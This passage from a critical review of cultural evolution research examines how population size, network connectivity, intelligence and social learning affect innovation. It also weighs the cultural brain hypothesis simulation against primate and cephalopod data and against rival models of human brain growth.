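They call the result preliminary, and it rests on only eleven languages, all from one continent. Contact with foreigners might instead explain it, but they had figures on second-language speakers for only four of the languages. They used present-day numbers of speakers, although many word forms date from before English and Spanish spread around the world. The measurements could also contribute to the result. The data came from Google's collection, and if it held less text in the smaller languages, estimates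 of predictability would be noisier for them, which would lower their correlations.

Bromham and colleagues' study of Polynesian languages is in some ways closer to the theory, because it looks at both gains and losses of words. Larger populations were more likely to gain new words and less likely to lose old ones.

### Too few connections or too many

In Henrich's formula, having more people to learn from always helps. Muthukrishna and Henrich add an exception for societies where everyone can see everyone else's work. People there may all copy the same leader and stop exploring alternatives, which leaves fewer different ideas to combine.

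Derex and Boyd tested this with a computer game in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that 144 students played in groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to design a virus remedy by combining three ingredients at a time. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate routes, and the best remedies needed advanced ingredients from both.

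In half of the 24 groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each attempt. In the other half, students worked in pairs, and from the 36th attempt individuals occasionally visited another pair. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found the advanced ingredients on both routes, but none of the fully connected groups did. The fully connected groups scored higher at first, but they found their best remedies after only 35 attempts on average and then stayed on one route. Partial isolation did not always produce variety, since in three groups all the pairs took the same route, the number expected if each pair had chosen at random.

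Derex and Boyd designed the game to reward combining two routes. They point out that well-connected groups did better in an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, in which players could jump from any solution to any other. Ingredients in Derex and Boyd's game were also easy to copy, so a pair was unlikely to lose what it knew. Real crafts are harder to copy, and isolated groups would suffer the losses that Henrich's model predicts. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate level of connection to be best.

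Simulations suggest that the best level of connection depends on how information travels. In *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021) simulated a similar task in populations of 64, 144 and 324, comparing fully connected networks with six kinds of partly connected network. When inventors told all their contacts at once, fully connected populations were 65 per cent slower than partly connected ones to combine the two routes, on a measure based on logged times. When each person told only one other at a time, they were 3 per cent slower, because information spread slowly enough for both routes to survive.

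No kind of network was always best. Networks of tightly knit groups often combined ideas sooner when people passed on news one at a time, but in large populations they were the slowest to spread the result. These differences were small compared with the effect of chance, but larger populations were consistently faster.

Connections can also improve one aspect of a culture while harming another. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (Smolla and Akçay, 2019) describes a model in which better-connected groups became more proficient but kept fewer skills. In the model from *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025), additional links always helped people develop skills further but reduced the number of skills they invented. Average payoffs were highest at an intermediate number of links.

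Muthukrishna and Henrich think that real societies would still gain from more connections, because people know a far smaller share of their country's population than participants in an experiment know of their group. This is plausible for countries, but less so for a research team or a small firm.

Variety also has drawbacks. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) models people who can divide a fixed learning capacity b among M fields. A specialist reaches skill b in one field, while someone who studies all of them equally reaches only b/M in each. Specialists collectively know more, but they have less knowledge in common and find it harder to work together. Larger populations can support more specialization, so New York can have doctors who treat one part of the kidney, while a small town needs a general physician.

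Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that sociality, transmission fidelity and diversity can each either help or harm innovation. This is more realistic than the 2004 formula but harder to test. If more contact can either help or harm, almost any result will fit the theory unless researchers predict in advance which level of contact is best.

### Is it better to be social than smart?

Muthukrishna and Henrich claim that sociality matters more than raw intelligence, and that intelligence itself depends largely on what people learn from others. They note that IQ correlates only weakly with measures of creativity, at about 0.20. They argue that IQ tests measure skills that industrial societies teach and reward. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, IQ rose by an estimated 3.7 points for each extra year. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, age explained 52 per cent of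 the variation in children's scores in places with schools, but less than 1 per cent in places without them.

The Norwegian estimate is strong evidence that schooling raises test scores, because the reform changed how long children stayed at school for reasons unrelated to their ability. The Tsimane comparison is weaker evidence, because villages with schools may also differ in other ways. But neither shows that ability matters little for invention. If schools make people better at reasoning, and better reasoners invent more, then raising intelligence is one way a society becomes more innovative.

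Even a correlation of 0.20 between IQ and creativity can matter for rare achievements. If both traits are normally distributed, people with an IQ two standard deviations above average are about three times as likely as people in general to be among the most creative 0.1%.

The strongest objection comes from Henrich's own formula. Muthukrishna and Henrich allow that intelligence may help people copy accurately, which would lower α. With β = 1, reducing α from 9 to 8 helps as much as multiplying the population by 2.7, and reducing it to 6.7 as much as multiplying it by ten. A society of somewhat better learners could therefore match a much larger one. Muthukrishna and Henrich can answer that teaching and writing also lower α, but measurement is needed to determine how much of the difference between societies comes from intelligence and how much from teaching and writing.

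An experiment reported in Derex and Boyd's *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015) supports part of each position. Participants' reasoning was important in producing innovations, but people in groups made more complex artefacts than people who worked alone for the same amount of time.

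## Could the same process have enlarged the human brain?

Brain size in the human lineage more than tripled over the last few million years, although brains use a lot of energy and large heads make birth harder. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulation to explore whether learning could have driven this growth.

Muthukrishna and colleagues propose two hypotheses. The cultural brain hypothesis holds that, in animals generally, brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal learns it alone or from others. The cumulative cultural brain hypothesis adds that, under narrow conditions, this process can become self-reinforcing. As knowledge builds up over generations, selection favours brains that can hold more of it, and larger brains let more knowledge build up. They think this happened to our ancestors, but stress that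 either hypothesis could be true without the other.

The better-known social brain hypothesis, which the psychologist Robin Dunbar developed, holds that large brains evolved to cope with life in large groups, for example by keeping track of relationships and outwitting rivals. In the cultural account, a large group matters mainly because it contains more knowledge to learn, about anything from finding water to deceiving a rival. Group size is also partly a result of learning, since animals that know more can feed a larger group.

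### How the simulation works

The simulation follows 50 groups for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at human generation lengths. Each group starts with ten individuals who have tiny brains and no knowledge. In the main runs, these first individuals don't learn from one another. Four inherited traits can evolve: brain size, the tendency to learn socially, the tendency to learn from adults other than the parent, and the ability to pick out knowledgeable teachers. Reproduction is asexual, so each individual has one parent.

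In the first round of learning, a newborn either copies its parent or learns alone. In the second, those who learned alone try again, while some social learners copy another adult and the rest learn nothing more. Some individuals then migrate to another group, taking their knowledge with them. Finally, each individual either dies or survives to reproduce, and its risk of dying depends on its brain size and knowledge.

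Muthukrishna and colleagues varied four main parameters:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | Transmission fidelity | Average share of a teacher's knowledge that a learner acquires | 0.75 to 1 |
| ζ | Asocial learning efficacy | Average share of its own brain that an individual fills by learning alone | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| λ | Returns to knowledge | How far knowledge offsets the survival cost of a brain | 0 to 2 |
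| φ | Reproductive skew | How strongly births favour the most knowledgeable | 0 to 1 |

Learners vary around these averages, so a few surpass their teachers. An individual with brain size b and knowledge a dies before reproducing with probability

d = (b²/10,000) · exp(−λa/b)

Knowledge (a) cannot exceed brain size (b), so a/b is the share of the brain that is full. For a brain of size 50 and λ = 1, the risk of death is 0.25 with no knowledge and about 0.09 with a full brain. If λ is 2, the risk with a full brain falls to 0.03.

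In this formula, a larger brain never improves survival, even when it is full of knowledge. With λ = 1, a full brain of size 60 carries a 0.13 risk of death, compared with 0.09 for a full brain of size 50. Knowledge lowers the risk that comes with a large brain, but any benefit of a larger brain has to come through births. Knowledgeable individuals have more young than their neighbours if φ is above zero, and knowledgeable groups can grow larger.

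### When knowledge takes off

Muthukrishna and colleagues treated the end state of each run as a species. Most species relied mainly on asocial learning, and fewer relied mainly on social learning. Because these proportions depend on the parameter values the researchers chose, they do not indicate how common social learning should be in nature.

Some of the social species reached cumulative culture. A species met this standard if an individual with an average brain, learning alone, would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the group's average knowledge. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

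Transmission fidelity (τ) mattered most. When the simulation started with social learners, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions if τ was above about 0.85. When it started with asocial learners, which the researchers consider more realistic, τ had to be close to 1.

Some arithmetic helps explain the difference. Suppose individuals with brains of size 50 fill half of them on average by learning alone, and so know 25 units. A newborn that copies an average parent with a fidelity of 0.9 acquires only 22.5 units. Copying is better than learning alone if the learner finds a teacher who knows more than about 28 units, but the tendency to look for such teachers has to evolve first. Social learners who copy only their parents also miss the second round of learning. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that this rule puts social learning at a disadvantage and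 may exaggerate how high τ must be.

Take-off also required ancestors who were good at learning alone, because social learners need something worth copying. Even when everyone started as a social learner, asocial learners soon took over, and social learning recovered only after the asocial learners had produced enough knowledge. Species ended up with smaller brains and less knowledge if ζ, the efficiency of learning alone, was low. If it was very high, copying rarely beat learning alone. The second result follows partly from defining cumulative culture as knowledge that nobody could reach alone. If individuals can fill 90 per cent of their brains unaided, social learning can add at most 11 per cent to what they know.

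Brains shrank for a time as social learners replaced asocial ones, because social learners could acquire knowledge from others without working it out themselves. Brains grew again once most of the population learned socially. In the mathematical supplement, Muthukrishna and colleagues show that, other things being equal, social learners should end up with larger brains than asocial learners, because social learning spreads only where it fills more of the brain's capacity with knowledge than asocial learning does.

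Cumulative culture was most likely when φ was about 0.01. At that value, an individual who knows ten units more than the group average would have only about 5 per cent more offspring on average than an average member. At φ = 1, an individual ten units below average would have almost none. This competition quickly produced large-brained asocial learners, but it also removed the variation that social learning needed to spread, and many populations died out. Muthukrishna and colleagues compare a low φ to near-monogamy or communal child-rearing. That comparison is only an interpretation, because the simulation doesn't model mating, and anything that evened out births would have the same effect.

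Finally, λ had to be high enough for knowledge to outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain. The researchers interpret a high λ as a rich environment, where a little knowledge gives access to many calories, but it could equally mean that a little knowledge is enough to avoid predators.

### Simulated species and real primates

Muthukrishna and colleagues compared correlations across their simulated species with published correlations across primates:

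| Traits | Simulated social learners | Simulated asocial learners | Primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69, or 0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry |
| Brain size and juvenile period | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and juvenile period | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

They looked for similar patterns rather than equal numbers, because they had not tuned the simulation to match these figures. The first two rows are almost the same result, so they are less encouraging than they look. To match field studies, which count incidents of social learning, they multiplied each species' tendency to learn socially by its group size. Among social learners, the resulting measure has a correlation of 0.98 with group size.

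Part of the link between brain size and group size is also built in. The number of individuals that a group can support is

k = 10A + 10

where A is its members' average knowledge. A group that knows nothing can support 10 individuals, and one with an average of 50 can support 510. Since individuals need large brains to hold much knowledge, large brains and large groups will tend to occur together even if nobody learns from anyone else. This explains why asocial species still show a correlation of 0.42. The stronger correlation among social species is more informative, because larger groups give social learners more to learn. To isolate that effect, one would have to run the simulation with k fixed.

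The match is worst for the juvenile period. The simulation does not measure its length, and instead uses the probability of learning from a non-parent in the second round. Muthukrishna and colleagues say this is closer to adolescence, which few species have. The positive correlations are weak and appear only when the most social species are included. Among species with a moderate reliance on social learning, which they liken to capuchins and chimpanzees, the correlation between brain size and juvenile period is −0.08, and could easily be zero. The simulation therefore does not explain why larger-brained primates generally take longer to grow up.

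### What the simulation leaves out

In the simulation, interconnectedness depends on migration between groups. In the published paper, Muthukrishna and colleagues write that they fixed the migration rate at 10 per cent to reduce the number of parameters, but later give its range as 0 to 20 per cent. The preprint has the same inconsistency. Either way, they do not list migration among their key parameters or report results for different rates, so the paper provides no evidence on how interconnectedness affects brain size.

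In a separate simulation, described in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) found that brain size and culture can each promote the other's growth in a social species that occasionally invents useful but mentally demanding behaviours. This was more likely when some of the behaviours benefited individuals and others benefited the group, in which case it could happen at various levels of migration.

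Muthukrishna and colleagues name several other limits. They held τ and φ constant within each run, although teaching and mating customs evolve too, and they suspect that selection would have increased τ. They treated all knowledge as a single quantity, so the simulation cannot show what happens when people combine two skills, which their 2016 paper describes as a main source of innovation. They also used only one value for the effect of knowledge on group size, because changing it made groups too large to simulate.

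### Tests on other animals

The most direct recent test uses animals that learn mostly alone. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have large brains for invertebrates, but most are solitary and die after breeding once, and many eat their own kind. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, including Muthukrishna, registered their predictions before compiling data on 79 species for *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026). If the 2018 model is right about asocial learners, brain size in these animals should depend on the richness of their habitat and not on social life.

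After adjustment for body size and shared ancestry, species that live on or near the seafloor had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger than those of open-water species (95 per cent credible interval 0.08 to 1.07). Species found in shallower water also had larger brains. Living in groups was not associated with a larger brain (estimate −0.26, interval −0.60 to 0.17).

These results fit the model, but, as Basava and colleagues acknowledge, they also fit other theories in which the environment drives brain size. The researchers did not measure calories directly, but assumed that shallow water and the seafloor are richer in them. Their prediction about social life was also hard to disprove, since they would have accepted a weak, absent or negative relationship with brain size as support. The 2018 simulation had given a correlation of 0.42 between brain size and group size among asocial learners.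 Because cephalopods have little or no culture, the study cannot test whether culture enlarges brains.

Evidence on the social brain hypothesis is mixed. Basava and colleagues cite studies which found that solitary reptiles had larger brains than social ones, and that the largest-brained whales and dolphins lived in medium-sized groups. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses of primate brains. Social behaviour was consistently associated with the absolute size of the brain and of the neocortex (its outer layer), while diet and life history were associated with brain size relative to the body. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from measuring brains differently. But a link between brain size and group size does not favour either the social or the cultural account, because both predict it.

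### Other explanations of the human brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, based their model on the energy the brain needs. In it, a growing female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her learn skills for obtaining more energy, which she can do alone, with a partner, in competition with another individual, or with a partner against another pair.

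In the model, brains and bodies of human size evolved when 60 per cent of these challenges were solitary struggles with nature, 30 per cent were cooperative and 10 per cent were between groups. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills instead of developing their own. González-Forero and Gardner chose the mixture that best matched adult humans, so the close match to adult size is weak evidence. The same mixture also gave roughly the right ages for childhood, adolescence and adulthood, which is stronger evidence.

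Muthukrishna and colleagues see the two models as potentially complementary, and compare the large share of ecological challenges to a high λ. The comparison is loose, because λ measures how much knowledge offsets the disadvantages of a large brain, not what the knowledge is for. Culture may also matter in the energy model, where human-sized brains evolved only if learning still brought large benefits as skill increased. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that a shared pool of knowledge could have made this possible.

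Later work on the energy model challenges the idea that selection favoured large brains at all. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), large brains evolve as a by-product of selection for a greater number of mature ovarian follicles, which raises fertility. A challenging environment and what looks like cumulative culture affect development so that mutations that add follicles also tend to enlarge the brain. However, the model assumes that fertility is proportional to the number of follicles, which limits how much selection can favour large brains directly.

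González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, compared this model with fossils. It reproduced the growth of the *Homo sapiens* brain fairly well, but its Neanderthal brains reached full size far too early. The model's Neanderthals also had brains 45 per cent larger than those of *Homo erectus* but only 7 per cent more skill, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that large brains evolved to hold more knowledge. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles argue that correlations across living species are weak evidence for what caused a unique event in human evolution. That objection also applies to the primate comparisons in the 2018 paper.

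In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius argue that a change in social life came first. Hunter-gatherers form pair bonds, have weak hierarchies and often move between camps. Weak hierarchies let learners watch skilled people closely, whereas low-ranking chimpanzees have fewer chances to do so. This could explain how our ancestors came to copy accurately enough for a take-off, a level of accuracy that the 2018 simulation takes as given. But the argument relies heavily on evidence from present-day hunter-gatherers, which cannot show the order of these changes.

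Migliano and Vinicius also describe a BaYaka population in the Congo whose members collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knew them all. When people divide knowledge this way, a society can accumulate more of it without anyone needing a larger brain.
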